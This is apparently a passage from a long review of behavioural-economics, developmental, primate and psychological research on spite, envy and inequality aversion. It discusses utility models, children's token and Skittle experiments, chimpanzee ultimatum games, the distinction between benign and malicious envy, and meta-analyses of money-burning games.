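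The Fehr–Schmidt formula, which averages the gaps over the other players, gives her a utility of 2 − α in the first case and 2 − 1.5α − 0.5β in the second. If she dislikes inequality, she should always help the poorest. Under Levine's formula, which adds the others' payoffs together, she is indifferent because the others have 6 dollars between them either way. Neither formula explains why she would help the richest, because neither has a term for rank. A person who cares about her rank need not want the poorest player to stay poor, and she has no reason to object to a gift too small to push her into last place.

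Kuziemko and colleagues also found in survey data that people earning just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it. An increase would leave no group paid less than them. But they might also fear for their jobs or hours, so the survey is weaker evidence than the experiments, in which chance decided who was near the bottom.

### Children who pay to be ahead

Many young children will accept less for themselves to get ahead of a child who has done nothing to them. In a study published in 2014, Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn asked children to divide valuable tokens between themselves and another child who would arrive later in the day. In one choice, according to Yale Daily News, a child could give both of them eight tokens, or take seven and leave the other child with none. Among five- and six-year-olds, 37 percent chose the fair option over the one that gave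 them the biggest lead, compared with 71.6 percent of nine- and ten-year-olds.

Envy, inequality aversion and retaliation cannot explain why a child would prefer seven tokens for herself and none for the other child to eight each, because the fair option would have left the two children equal and the other child was absent and could not act. She makes this choice under Levine's formula if a is below −0.125, and under the Fehr–Schmidt formula if β is below about −0.14.

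The choice still does not show whether the children wanted the other child to have nothing or wanted to be ahead. Sheskin's description of children who "spitefully take a cost in order to be at a relative advantage" combines the two motives. The children also gave up only one token for a lead of seven, and a five-year-old may treat any division of tokens as a game to win. About 63 percent of the younger children chose the lead, compared with the 11 to 15 percent of adults who destroyed a passive partner's money in one-sided games. But those adults had to destroy money their partners already had, whereas the children only had to withhold tokens.

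McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014), in *Children reject inequity out of spite*, tested how adults and children aged four to nine respond to getting less than a partner. According to Yale Daily News, the participant could accept one Skittle while the partner got four, or reject the offer and leave both with none. In a second situation, the partner already had the four Skittles, so rejecting the offer took away only the participant's one. Children, but not adults, rejected the offer more often when doing so deprived the partner.

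This comparison resembles the one between the ultimatum game and the impunity game, and it has the same weakness. It shows that the children were not just refusing out of frustration, but it doesn't separate spite from a dislike of being behind. Rejecting closed a gap of three Skittles in the first situation and widened it to four in the second, so a child who dislikes being behind, with an α above 1/3, would reject in the first and accept in the second without being spiteful.

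The adults' behaviour fits the finding that responders tolerate unequal offers more when nobody chose them. In such experiments, the researchers set out the sweets, so there is no greedy partner to punish. Children seem to pay less attention to who is responsible. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2016) had children act as responders and found no sign that any age group considered the proposer's intentions.

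### How the behaviour changes with age

The youngest children show little concern about being behind. In an experiment in *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children*, children got one reward either way and chose whether their partner got one or two. Children aged two and a half to three and a half denied their partner the second reward 52 percent of the time, which is no different from chance, while those aged five and a half to six and a half did so 67 percent of the time.

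Children also seem to become more willing to give up rewards to avoid being behind during these years. In *Exploring disadvantageous inequality aversion in children*, four-year-olds preferred equality to being behind but would not give up stickers for it. Six-year-olds were more willing to do so, particularly to stop a partner from getting many more stickers than they had.

Older children also refuse allocations that favour them. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) report that children become averse to getting less than another child at about age four, and to getting more at about eight. Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, found both aversions in eight-year-olds. A child who turns down four sweets because another child would get only one is not acting out of spite, since she gives up four sweets and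 the other child loses only one.

The trend continues into adolescence. In *The development of egalitarianism, altruism, spite and parochialism in childhood and adolescence*, Fehr, Glätzle-Rützler and Sutter (2013) used allocation choices to classify 717 people aged 8 to 17 as egalitarian, altruistic or spiteful. Spitefulness fell sharply with age and altruism became much more common. Egalitarianism also became less common, so the older participants were not just insisting more strictly on equal shares.

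Bueno-Guerra and colleagues found that older children disliked being behind more than younger ones did. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, many children seem to start out liking to be ahead (a negative β) and later come to dislike it (a positive β), while their dislike of being behind (a positive α) persists or grows.

The ages at which children's behavior changes vary between experiments. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues found an aversion to being ahead in six-year-olds, about the age at which most of Sheskin's participants gave up part of their own payoff to get ahead. Peter Blake, who worked on several of these studies, told Yale Daily News that this variation made him wary of explaining the changes by maturation. He expected context and cultural norms to matter.

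### Chimpanzees, bonobos and capuchin monkeys

Chimpanzees punish thieves but seem not to mind when another animal merely has more. In an experiment that Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2007, a chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table, putting the food on it out of every animal's reach. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* reports that chimpanzees almost never did this while eating from the table themselves. When a second chimpanzee stole the food by sliding the table away, the first collapsed it half the time.

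Envy did not seem to make the chimpanzees more destructive. According to Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment*, when the food was out of reach but nobody had stolen it, they collapsed the table about 30 percent of the time, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating. They also seem to take revenge only for thefts from themselves. *Human and nonhuman norms*, a 2024 review, reports that researchers could not get chimpanzees to collapse a thief's table when the victim was a third animal.

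In two other experiments, chimpanzees could affect a partner's food at no cost to themselves. The Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006) describes one in which they could send food to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and behaved neither altruistically nor spitefully. In the other, they were as likely to block a partner's access to food as to allow it, according to the University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism*.

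Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested whether chimpanzees would give up food to punish an unfair offer. One chimpanzee, the proposer, pulled one of two trays halfway towards the cages. Another, the responder, then had one minute to pull it the rest of the way, which let both eat. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder.

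The 11 chimpanzees rejected this 8/2 split only 5 percent of the time when the proposer could have offered five each, and 14 percent of the time when the alternative was ten and none. People, by contrast, reject 8/2 most often when the proposer has passed up an equal split. A chimpanzee that rejected the split gave up two raisins so that the proposer lost eight, the same one-to-four ratio as when a child gives up one Skittle so that another child loses four.

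Children and chimpanzees had different ways of refusing, however. Moran's *It's Not Fair!* describes how children in Blake's experiments accept or refuse Skittles by pulling a green or a red handle. A chimpanzee had to refuse by not pulling anything for a minute, which it may have found difficult. Responders accepted 56 percent of the offers that gave them nothing, and in separate trials they often pulled the rod when there was no food to gain. Some acceptances of 8/2 may therefore have been failures of self-control. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the chimpanzees rejected 44 percent of the zero offers and none of the equal ones. They also threw tantrums or made displays in fewer than 2 percent of trials, compared with 40 percent when the same animals had food taken from them in an earlier study.

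In *Theft in an ultimatum game* (Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues, 2012), chimpanzee and bonobo proposers could steal from the responders' portions. They consistently did, but the responders still accepted any nonzero amount that was left. Chimpanzees apparently retaliate against theft when they only have to pull a rope, but not when they would have to give up food.

Chimpanzees will keep food from others when they gain by it. Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment*, gave ten chimpanzees a seesaw that directed food either to a place they shared with a dominant animal or to one that only they could reach. The chimpanzees changed its direction in 25.9 percent of trials when the food was heading for the shared place, but in only 9.6 percent when it was heading for the private one. This is not evidence of spite,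 because shutting out the dominant animal helped them secure the food.

In a Yale experiment, by contrast, capuchin monkeys collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food, including when humans had handed the partner that food (Hathaway 2016, *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*, Yale Alumni Magazine). The researchers accepted that the monkeys might simply dislike inequality.

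### Evidence for an inborn drive

Some signs of rivalry appear very early. *There Is No Joy like Malicious Joy* reports that children as young as 24 months showed signs of schadenfreude, or pleasure at another's misfortune, when an unequal situation ended. This makes an inborn motive more plausible, but two-year-olds have had time to learn rivalry by competing for attention and toys. The lack of a clear preference at about age three does not rule out an inborn motive, since some inborn traits, such as those of puberty, appear late.

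Such a motive could plausibly have evolved. Blake and colleagues (2015) point out that refusing to get less than a peer leaves an individual worse off at first, but can bring later benefits by denying competitors an advantage and by signalling that the individual will not tolerate exploitation. A child could also discover these benefits through experience. The decline of spite in later childhood could mean that the motive weakens or that children learn to restrain it.

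The differences between species are just as hard to interpret. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that human concern for fairness evolved after the human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos. But humans also grow up with norms about sharing that apes do not learn, so the difference in behaviour may not come from a difference in inborn motives.

Yale Alumni Magazine suggests that people may have inherited spite. Capuchins are more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are, so if humans and capuchins inherited spite from a common ancestor, the chimpanzee line must have lost it. Spite could also have evolved twice, or the experiments may measure different things in different species.

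An animal can evidently compete for rank without caring how much others have to eat, as long as it has no chance of getting that food itself. Chimpanzees are indifferent to a neighbour's food, but Kaufhold and colleagues describe how subordinate chimpanzees plan around dominant ones. Struggles for dominance also occur in many other species.

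## Malicious and benign envy

Economists usually infer envy from what players do with money, so they struggle to tell an envious player from one who dislikes inequality. Psychologists usually ask people what they feel, and many now distinguish malicious envy, which motivates people to pull others down, from benign envy, which motivates them to catch up. If this distinction is right, only malicious envy should make people pay to destroy a richer player's money.

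### Two Dutch words for envy

Dutch has two common words for envy. *Afgunst* comes from a phrase meaning to begrudge, and *benijden* from a medieval word for being unable to bear something. Van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2009), in *Leveling Up and Down*, first checked that Dutch speakers distinguish the two. They told 48 people about two footballers, one who felt *benijden* and one who felt *afgunst* when a teammate won a place on a professional team. Forty-two thought the footballer who felt *benijden* was more likely to start training more, and 41 thought the one who felt *afgunst* was more likely to commit a mean foul against the teammate.

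In the main study, 160 students at Tilburg University each described a time when they had strongly felt benign envy, malicious envy, admiration or resentment, with 40 students for each emotion. They then rated their feelings, thoughts, urges and actions from 0 to 8. The two kinds of envy differed significantly on 18 of the 20 questions. These are some of the average ratings:

| | Benign envy | Malicious envy | Admiration | Resentment |
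|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt frustrated | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Thought of injustice done to me | 3.8 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Wanted to improve my own position | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Hoped the other would fail in something | 3.9 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Tried to hurt the other's position | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Complimented the other sincerely | 5.7 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 1.7 |

Benign envy was frustrating, while admiration was pleasant. In most of the envy stories, the writers also explicitly compared themselves with the other person, which was rare in stories of admiration or resentment.

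Malicious envy led to more ill will than action. Students who recalled it had often hoped that the other person would fail, but their average rating for having tried to hurt that person's position was only 3.5 out of 8. Those who recalled resentment reported trying harder to harm the other person. This fits the evidence from bargaining and joy-of-destruction games that people are more willing to hurt someone who has wronged them.

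The students described events from memory and may have played down behaviour they were ashamed of. Students asked to recall an episode of *afgunst* will also choose one that fits the word, so the contrast partly reflects what the two words mean.

### The same two groups in the United States and Spain

English and Spanish each have a single main word for envy. Van de Ven and colleagues asked 70 students at Cornell University to describe an experience of envy and answer seven questions about it. They used latent class analysis to test whether the answers fell into distinct groups.

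This method assumes that the answers come from a mixture of groups, each with its own typical pattern, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. For a given number of groups, a computer finds the patterns and group sizes that make the actual answers most likely. It also estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group. More groups nearly always fit the data better, so researchers compare the results using the Bayesian information criterion:

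BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of estimated quantities, and L is the likelihood of the answers under the model. A lower BIC is better, and the first term penalises extra groups.

In the Spanish study, 49 people recorded every evening for two weeks whether they had felt envy that day. The 39 who had felt it answered questions about the experience the same evening, which reduced the risk of faulty memory.

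| Number of groups | BIC, United States | BIC, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1264 | 211 |
| Two | 1214 | 163 |
| Three | 1216 | 164 |
| Four | 1222 | 185 |

A model with two groups had the lowest BIC in both countries, and the groups resembled the two Dutch emotions. In the United States, 38 students fell into the benign group and 32 into the malicious one. In Spain, the numbers were 15 and 24. The American groups differed most clearly in hostility. On the scale from 0 to 8, the malicious group averaged 4.8 for hoping the other person would fail, compared with 0.8 for the benign group. For wanting to hurt the person, the averages were 2.9 and 0.2.

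There is strong evidence against a single group, but not for exactly two groups. A common approximation converts a BIC difference of d into odds of e^(d/2) to 1. The BIC difference between two and three groups was 2 in the United States and 1 in Spain, so the odds in favour of two were only about 2.7 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. The researchers had also chosen the American questions to separate benign from malicious envy, so the analysis was unlikely to reveal a third kind that they had not thought of.

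Latent class analysis can also split people into groups when they differ only by degree, for example in how hostile they feel. Van de Ven (2016), in *Envy and Its Consequences*, cites a replication by R. G. Falcon that used taxometric analysis, a method for distinguishing separate categories from a continuum.

The groups differed less clearly in effort than in hostility, even though a wish to improve oneself defines benign envy. American students in the benign group reported trying only slightly harder to achieve their goals than those in the malicious group (5.3 against 4.4), and the difference was just short of statistically significant. In Spain, even the malicious group showed little ill will. When asked whether they hoped the other person would fail, their average answer was between "no" and "somewhat".

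### Deservingness and control

An appraisal is a person's judgement of a situation, and that judgement gives rise to an emotion. According to Van de Ven, two appraisals determine which form of envy arises. The envious person judges whether the other person deserves the advantage and whether she has any control over improving her own position.

The Dutch stories fit this account. Independent judges found complaints of unfairness in 78 percent of the stories about malicious envy and 30 percent of those about benign envy. They found a sense of little control in 83 and 53 percent, respectively. To test the appraisals directly, the same researchers later asked 136 people to recall one of the four emotions and rate what had caused it. People who recalled malicious envy thought the other person's advantage was less deserved, and felt less control over the situation, than those who recalled benign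 envy. People who recalled resentment more often blamed the other person, while those who recalled malicious envy blamed circumstances.

In a follow-up experiment, 124 people imagined working in a call centre where a colleague got a raise and they did not. The colleague had brought in either more or fewer clients than the participant, whose next chance of a raise was either three months or a year away. Participants rated their likely reactions from 0 to 8.

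| | Colleague deserved the raise | Colleague did not deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign envy | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Malicious envy | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The length of the wait did not affect malicious envy. A shorter wait increased benign envy from 4.9 to 5.9, but only when the colleague deserved the raise. People reported about the same amount of jealousy in every version, so the circumstances seemed to change the kind of envy but not its strength.

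The experiment measured only what people imagined they would feel and do. The researchers assessed benign envy by asking whether people would feel inspired and work harder, and malicious envy by asking whether they would gossip about the colleague and secretly wish for him or her to lose clients. But working harder makes little sense in a firm that gives raises to people who bring in fewer clients. The lower ratings for benign envy in the undeserved case could therefore reflect a realistic view of the firm.

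The experiment also did not fully separate appraisals of deservingness and control. On a seven-point scale, people's sense of control was 1.2 points lower when the raise was undeserved, but only 0.7 points lower when they had to wait longer. When the researchers took both ratings into account, malicious envy depended only on deservingness, while benign envy depended on both.

Envy may also depend on how close people are. Van de Ven describes a study in which Facebook users felt more benign envy towards people they were closer to, but did not feel less malicious envy towards them. He suggests that people tend to think their friends deserve what they get.

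### One envy or two

Some psychologists reject the division. Yochi Cohen-Charash and Elliott Larson argue that envy is a single painful emotion, and that circumstances determine whether it leads someone to attack the person they envy, work harder or do something else. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2020) set out these objections and reply to them in *Envy and Social Comparison*.

Cohen-Charash and Larson think that a theory with one kind of envy is simpler. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg reply that explaining behaviour requires circumstances in both theories, which differ only in where circumstances have their effect. In the theory with two kinds of envy, circumstances determine which kind a person feels, and that determines what she wants to do. If there is only one kind, circumstances determine what she does about it.

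This makes the theories hard to tell apart. In the call-centre experiment, people felt equally jealous whether or not the colleague deserved the raise, but their urges differed. They may have felt two kinds of envy equally strongly, or felt one kind and reacted to it differently.

The critics also object that researchers measure the two kinds inconsistently and neglect other reactions. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg agree that measurement should improve, but they regard reactions such as distracting oneself as ways of coping with envy, not part of it. They also note that Cohen-Charash's own measure, which treats envy as a single emotion, has two unrelated components, one about wanting what the other person has and the other about holding a grudge.

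Only 13 percent of the people in the American and Spanish studies scored high on both malicious and benign envy, and the two scores were negatively correlated (−0.36 and −0.49). These results are consistent with two separate emotions, but also with one emotion that usually takes only one form at a time.

The philosophy paper *Envy and Us* raises a different objection. It argues that "benign envy" is a combination of attitudes, such as desire for something and admiration for its owner, and that only hostile envy is a single emotion. The frustration that Dutch students recalled shows that benign envy is not simply admiration, but unsatisfied desire could also explain that frustration. The disagreement is also partly about how to define envy. Immanuel Kant's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excludes benign envy because it requires envy to aim, at least in a person's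 wishes, at destroying other people's good fortune.

Researchers still disagree about whether envy has one form or two. In 2020 Cohen-Charash and Manuel Gonzalez, who favour one, reviewed the dispute jointly with Jan Crusius and Jens Lange, who favour two. Milic (2024), in a dissertation on envy and personality, describes the debate as ongoing.

Whichever theory is right, researchers need to ask separately about hostility and the wish to improve. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether envy leads to pleasure at another's misfortune (schadenfreude). Those that measured envy with questions about hostility found a link, while those that used questions about wanting what the other person had did not. Van de Ven reports that he and his colleagues later found a link with malicious envy but not with benign envy, even after accounting for dislike and resentment.

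### Measuring a tendency to envy

Lange and Crusius published the Benign and Malicious Envy Scale in 2015 to measure how prone people are to each form. It has five statements for each, and people rate their agreement from 1 to 6. The *English version of the Dispositional Benign and Malicious Envy Scale (BeMaS)* includes a benign item about seeing another person's superior qualities, achievements or possessions and trying "to attain them for myself". One malicious item is "Seeing other people's achievements makes me resent them." A person's score for each form is the average of their five answers.

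Scores on the scale are related to some behaviour outside the laboratory. Van de Ven reports that Lange and Crusius found that long-distance runners who scored higher on benign envy set themselves harder goals and ran faster. Faster runners may also be more ambitious in general, so the finding does not show that envy improved their times.

In five studies with 1,225 people, reported in *The Evil Queen's dilemma*, Lange, Crusius and Hagemeyer linked the two forms of envy to different sides of narcissism. Benign envy was associated with narcissistic admiration, which involves seeking praise, and malicious envy with narcissistic rivalry, which involves putting others down.

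The malicious half of the scale seems to work more consistently across countries than the benign half. In *Cross-cultural comparison of the Benign and Malicious Envy Scale (BeMaS)*, Dinić et al. found that the malicious items measured the same thing in Serbian and American samples, but two of the five benign items worked differently in the two groups.

Benign envy can be harmful. In *Elucidating the dark side of envy* (2018), Lange, Paulhus and Crusius combined three studies with 3,123 people and found that benign envy was associated with manipulative, Machiavellian behaviour, while malicious envy was associated with both Machiavellian and psychopathic behaviour. Someone who wants to reach a rival's level may deceive or undermine the rival to get there. This is not spite, because the harm is only a means of getting ahead.

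### Prestige and dominance

Envy may help people protect their status. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg describe it as part of a set of mechanisms that evolved to monitor relative position. As evidence, they cite findings that men tend to envy wealth more and women tend to envy beauty more, a difference they connect to reproductive success. But culture could produce the same difference by teaching men and women to compete over different things.

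Lange and Crusius connect the two forms of envy to two ways of gaining status, prestige and dominance. Others freely grant a person prestige because they respect her skill or achievements, whereas she gains dominance through force or intimidation. In Lange and Crusius's account, benign envy motivates a person to gain prestige by becoming more accomplished, while malicious envy motivates her to challenge a rival's position.

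Researchers varied how successful people expressed pride. Van de Ven reports that winners who seemed confident and accomplished tended to arouse benign envy, while those who seemed arrogant and smug tended to arouse malicious envy. Confident pride suggests prestige, which an observer could hope to earn too, whereas arrogant pride suggests dominance, which the observer may want to resist.

A simpler explanation is that people dislike arrogance. They might want a smug person to fail even if that person were no better off than they were, and that would not be envy. Van de Ven suspects that the kind of pride matters because it affects whether people think the success is deserved. The link between benign envy and manipulation also complicates the account, since people can gain a reputation for skill dishonestly.

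### Envy and schadenfreude in the brain

In *When your gain is my pain and your pain is my gain* (2009), Hidehiko Takahashi and colleagues studied envy and schadenfreude using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. According to Pink Tentacle's *Brain thinks your pain my gain and vice versa* (2009), 19 university students read stories about fictional students, in which some characters were more successful than others and misfortunes later occurred.

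Participants felt more envy, and their anterior cingulate cortex was more active, when a character was superior in a way that mattered to them. Begley explains in *Your brain on schadenfreude or not* that part of this region is associated with the distress of physical pain. Participants' ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, became more active when they read about the downfall of someone they had envied. In a commentary on the study, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2009) concluded that these social emotions rely on much of the same circuitry as simple physical pains and pleasures.

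*The envious brain (2010)* reported a similar result with money. When participants lost money but learned that another player had lost more, their ventral striatum could be as active as it was after a real gain. Participants who won money expressed envy if the other player had won more.

These results make it more plausible that people take pleasure in a rival's loss, but they don't show that this pleasure drives spiteful behaviour. Nineteen people is a small sample, and the anterior cingulate cortex is active in many situations besides pain, so activity there does not prove that envy is a form of pain. Psychiatric Times' *Business pleasure and pain* adds that an association is not a cause, and asks whether schadenfreude would disappear if someone could switch off the ventral striatum. Participants in Takahashi's study also only read about misfortunes, and enjoying a rival's bad luck is different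 from paying to cause it.

### From envious feelings to costly behaviour

The best behavioural evidence concerns benign envy. In an experiment described by Van de Ven, students who felt benign envy towards another student worked longer on puzzles and did better at them than students who felt malicious envy or were in a control group. They also said they planned to study more the next semester. In other experiments, people who saw others receive chocolate before them became willing to pay more for it, and people who envied the owner of an attractive phone were willing to pay more for one. In each case, people gave up time or money, or said they would, to improve their own position.

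Most of the evidence on malicious envy consists of reported wishes and urges. Very little evidence links measured or induced malicious envy to money burning.

Bruttel, Güth and colleagues (2020), in *Do people harness deliberate ignorance to avoid envy and its detrimental effects?*, came close to testing that link. They gave each participant 3 euros and paired them with a passive partner, who had an 85 percent chance of receiving 15 euros and otherwise received 3. In two of the three versions, the participant could take up to 12 euros away from a richer partner at no cost. Participants also completed the malicious half of the envy scale.

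The study mainly tested whether people would avoid learning what their partners had, so as not to feel envious or act on it. Only 13 percent did so when they could not reduce the partner's payoff, and 20 percent when they could. Scores on the envy scale and the other questionnaires did not explain who avoided the information. People who avoided it did not deduct less than those who had to see the partner's payoff.

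That last result is only weak evidence that envy had little to do with the deductions. Not knowing the payoff should have reduced envy, but only about 16 people avoided the information when they could deduct money, and they still knew that their partners were probably richer. The study is also a limited test of malicious envy because participants answered the scale after making their decisions, so what they had just done could have influenced their answers. Deductions were also free, so anyone with even a slight dislike of being behind had a reason to make them.

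Wobker (2015), in *The Price of Envy*, measured envy in an experiment with 136 participants. Receiving less than another person could lead to envy and a later refusal to cooperate, which reduced total welfare by a sixth. People might refuse to cooperate because they want to pull a better-off partner down, or just because they want more for themselves. Van de Ven and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment by Craig Parks and others, in which envious people also cooperated less.

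Envy can also lead people to give up money without hurting anyone else. Bruttel and colleagues cite an online experiment by David Ronayne and Daniel Sgroi in which envious people were less likely to take good advice from someone richer. In a bingo experiment that van de Ven and Zeelenberg describe, participants paid 10 cents for each ball they drew and could win 7 dollars. They kept playing longer if the next player would take over their set of balls, apparently because they did not want to see someone else win with it. They may have been trying to avoid envy, but they could equally have been trying to avoid regret about stopping too soon.

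Some economists speak of "envy games" without measuring the emotion. In one type, which Bruttel and colleagues describe, a proposer chooses the total amount of money, of which the responder receives a fixed amount and the proposer receives the rest. The responder can then reject the outcome. Rejections were generally uncommon, but reached about 30 percent when rejecting left the proposer with nothing and cost the responder nothing. The responder had little to retaliate against, since the proposer had not taken anything from them, but either envy or a dislike of inequality could explain these rejections.

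Research on money burning offers little more. In their 2026 review, Jeon and Mago discuss studies of personality, mood and entrepreneurial attitudes in joy-of-destruction games and find the results on personality "decidedly mixed". None of these studies measured envy. The 2025 experiment with Czech and Slovak students measured empathy instead.

Money-burning experiments also give conflicting evidence about deservingness. Disadvantaged players at Warwick seemed to target undeserved money, as the theory of malicious envy predicts, but Celse found that players burned more when the money was earned. He attributes this to envy and resentment, though he did not measure either emotion. He also cites an experiment by Ronald Bosman and colleagues with the opposite result. One player could claim part of another's income, and the victim could respond by destroying that income. Victims destroyed more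 when the income was a windfall than when they had worked for it. But they were reacting to someone taking their money, so the experiment shows more about retaliation than envy.

Malicious envy is also indirectly connected to destroying money through Machiavellianism. People with more malicious envy tend to behave in more Machiavellian ways, and in the joy-of-destruction experiment in Montpellier, more Machiavellian people destroyed money more often. These two findings do not establish that more envious people destroy more. If both correlations were 0.3, for example, the correlation between envy and destruction could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

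## How common spite is across people, places and conditions

The share of people who destroy others' money varies widely between experiments. It was 62.5 percent at Warwick, but 8.6 percent when Czech and Slovak students made their choices simultaneously. In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo pooled such results in two meta-analyses. The larger covers 95 studies from 2000 onwards, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. The other is limited to money-burning and joy-of-destruction games and covers 51 studies with about 16,800 participants.

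Across all 95 studies, participants destroyed money in 29 percent of their opportunities (95 percent interval 27 to 32), and on average they destroyed about 20 percent of the maximum possible amount. That average includes those who destroyed nothing, so people who did destroy money must have destroyed well over half of the maximum on average.

The rate was highest, at 60 percent, in vendetta games, in which two players take turns and can each pay to steal some of the other's money or chance of winning a lottery. It was lowest, at 14 percent, in social dilemmas with counter-punishment. In these, players choose whether to cooperate, for example by paying into a common fund, and can then punish one another and retaliate for being punished. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo suggest that people feel fewer scruples in games that are openly about hostility, and that games about cooperation encourage them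 to cooperate. Retaliation probably raises the vendetta figure too. If Ann steals from Ben and the two then retaliate against each other for nine more turns, only the first of the ten destructive decisions was unprovoked.

### Why a destruction rate is not a rate of spite

The 29 percent is a share of decisions, not of people, so it could come from a few people who constantly destroy others' money or from many who do so occasionally. In the Ethiopian money-burning experiment, people burned nothing in more than half of their decisions, yet four in five burned money at least once.

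The meta-analyses also count any reduction of another player's income that brings no financial gain, whether the player acted out of spite, envy, revenge, fear or a wish to rank higher. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo left out games in which players can punish but not retaliate, because hostile punishment is hard to separate from punishment that promotes cooperation, but similar ambiguities remain in the games they kept.

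The overall average does not estimate a single underlying rate of spite. In every type of game, more than 70 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average also depends on which games researchers ran, and would have been higher if they had run more vendetta games.

*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the measured rate of spite depends on the experiment's design. In one experiment, Slovak adults were paired, given 2 euros each, and could each pay 20 cents to destroy 1 euro of their partner's money. When deciding alone, 13 percent said they would do so even if their partner left their money untouched. In a later experiment with the same stakes, the partner was passive, and participants could also pay 20 cents to give the partner an extra euro. Only 3.3 percent destroyed money,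 while 14.7 percent gave.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that a game with no option to help may make people think about conflict, or lead them to do what they believe the experimenter wants. Their follow-up gives this idea little support. With a passive partner, 4 percent of participants destroyed money when they could only harm and 3.2 percent when they could also help, not a significant difference. The partner's passivity may therefore explain more of the fall from the 13 percent found in an earlier survey. People may treat anyone who could have harmed them as an opponent, even if that person chose not to. A different company ran the earlier survey, so the samples may also have differed in other ways.

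These figures are among the best available on spite, because the passive partner had the same amount of money and the participants came from the general population. When both harming and helping were free, 5.1 percent of the adults deciding alone destroyed money. That rate is less than half the rate in the one-sided games that Jeon and Mago cite as evidence of pleasure in destruction, but higher than the 1.7 percent of Czech and Slovak students who counted as spiteful. A few of the adults who destroyed money may have wanted to be ahead or chosen carelessly, so 5.1 percent could overstate spite.

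### Fair procedures, observers and prices

In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo found that people destroyed others' money about 9 percentage points less often when the procedure was fair. They counted a procedure as fair if everyone received the same sum or earned money at the same rate for their effort.

Across all the games, people destroyed money about 15 percentage points less often when other participants could see what they did, though this estimate was only marginally significant. It made no clear difference if only the victim could see, as in the Czech and Slovak experiment.

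In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do so, but the average amount they destroyed did not clearly fall. Across all games, cost had no clear effect. The analysis compared only free and costly destruction, so it could not show whether people destroy less as the price rises.

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo expected players the experimenter had put at a disadvantage to destroy more, as envy and inequality aversion predict. They found no clear evidence of this. In the full set of studies, disadvantaged players if anything destroyed money less often than players in equal games. They suggest that disadvantaged players may expect little aggression from richer ones and respond with little of their own, or that inequality aversion may work differently when people can only harm others.

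The comparison may also be flawed, because it is largely between money-burning games and joy-of-destruction games, which can differ in other ways. Studies that vary inequality within the same game provide better evidence, but they also disagree. Players in Ethiopia burned more money from people who were further ahead of them, while participants in Rennes who could destroy money did so more often when they were ahead.

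People do not seem to destroy others' money more in the laboratory than elsewhere. In field experiments, they did so about 15 percentage points more often than in the laboratory, and online participants destroyed a larger share of the available money. But several field experiments took place in communities that had experienced scarcity or conflict, so the higher rates may reflect the participants as well as the setting.

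Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results, does not seem to inflate the figures either. Here it would favor studies with high rates of destruction, but participants in published studies destroyed about 7 percentage points less of the available money than those in unpublished ones. This comparison includes only 18 unpublished studies and omits experiments that researchers never wrote up.

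Across all games, destruction was lower in America and the Asia-Pacific region than in Europe, while Africa was about the same as Europe. Only four of the 95 studies took place in Africa, compared with 57 in Europe, so the African estimate depends on very few communities.

### Sorting people into preference types

Some researchers estimate how each person values other people's payoffs instead of counting destructive acts. Kerschbamer (2015) developed one such method, the equality equivalence test, in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*. Participants repeatedly choose between an equal and an unequal split with another person, who has no say.

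Suppose the equal split gives both people 10 dollars. In one set of choices, the alternative gives the other person 15 dollars and the participant between 8 and 12. A selfish participant takes the alternative whenever it pays her more than 10. A participant who turns down 10.50 to stop the other person from getting 15 dislikes being behind, and her α in the Fehr–Schmidt formula is above 0.11. In another set of choices, the alternative leaves the other person with only 5 dollars. A participant who accepts 9.50 to bring this about is paying to be ahead, and her β is below −0.11.

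Fehr and Charness collected results from nine uses of the test, two of them with the same German panel.

| Preference type | Students (five samples) | General population (four samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

The "envious or spiteful" group includes anyone who prefers the other person to earn less in one situation, either when ahead or when behind, and is not generous in the other. Someone who turns down 10.50 to avoid being behind but behaves selfishly when ahead belongs to this group, even though she would never pay to destroy an equal partner's money. The group's shares are therefore better read as upper limits on how common spite is than as estimates of it.

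In *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) gave 174 Swiss students many choices between pairs of payoffs. They then used a statistical model to find groups with similar preferences, without defining the types in advance. About 40 percent of the students were strongly altruistic, 50 percent moderately altruistic, and 10 percent "behindness averse".

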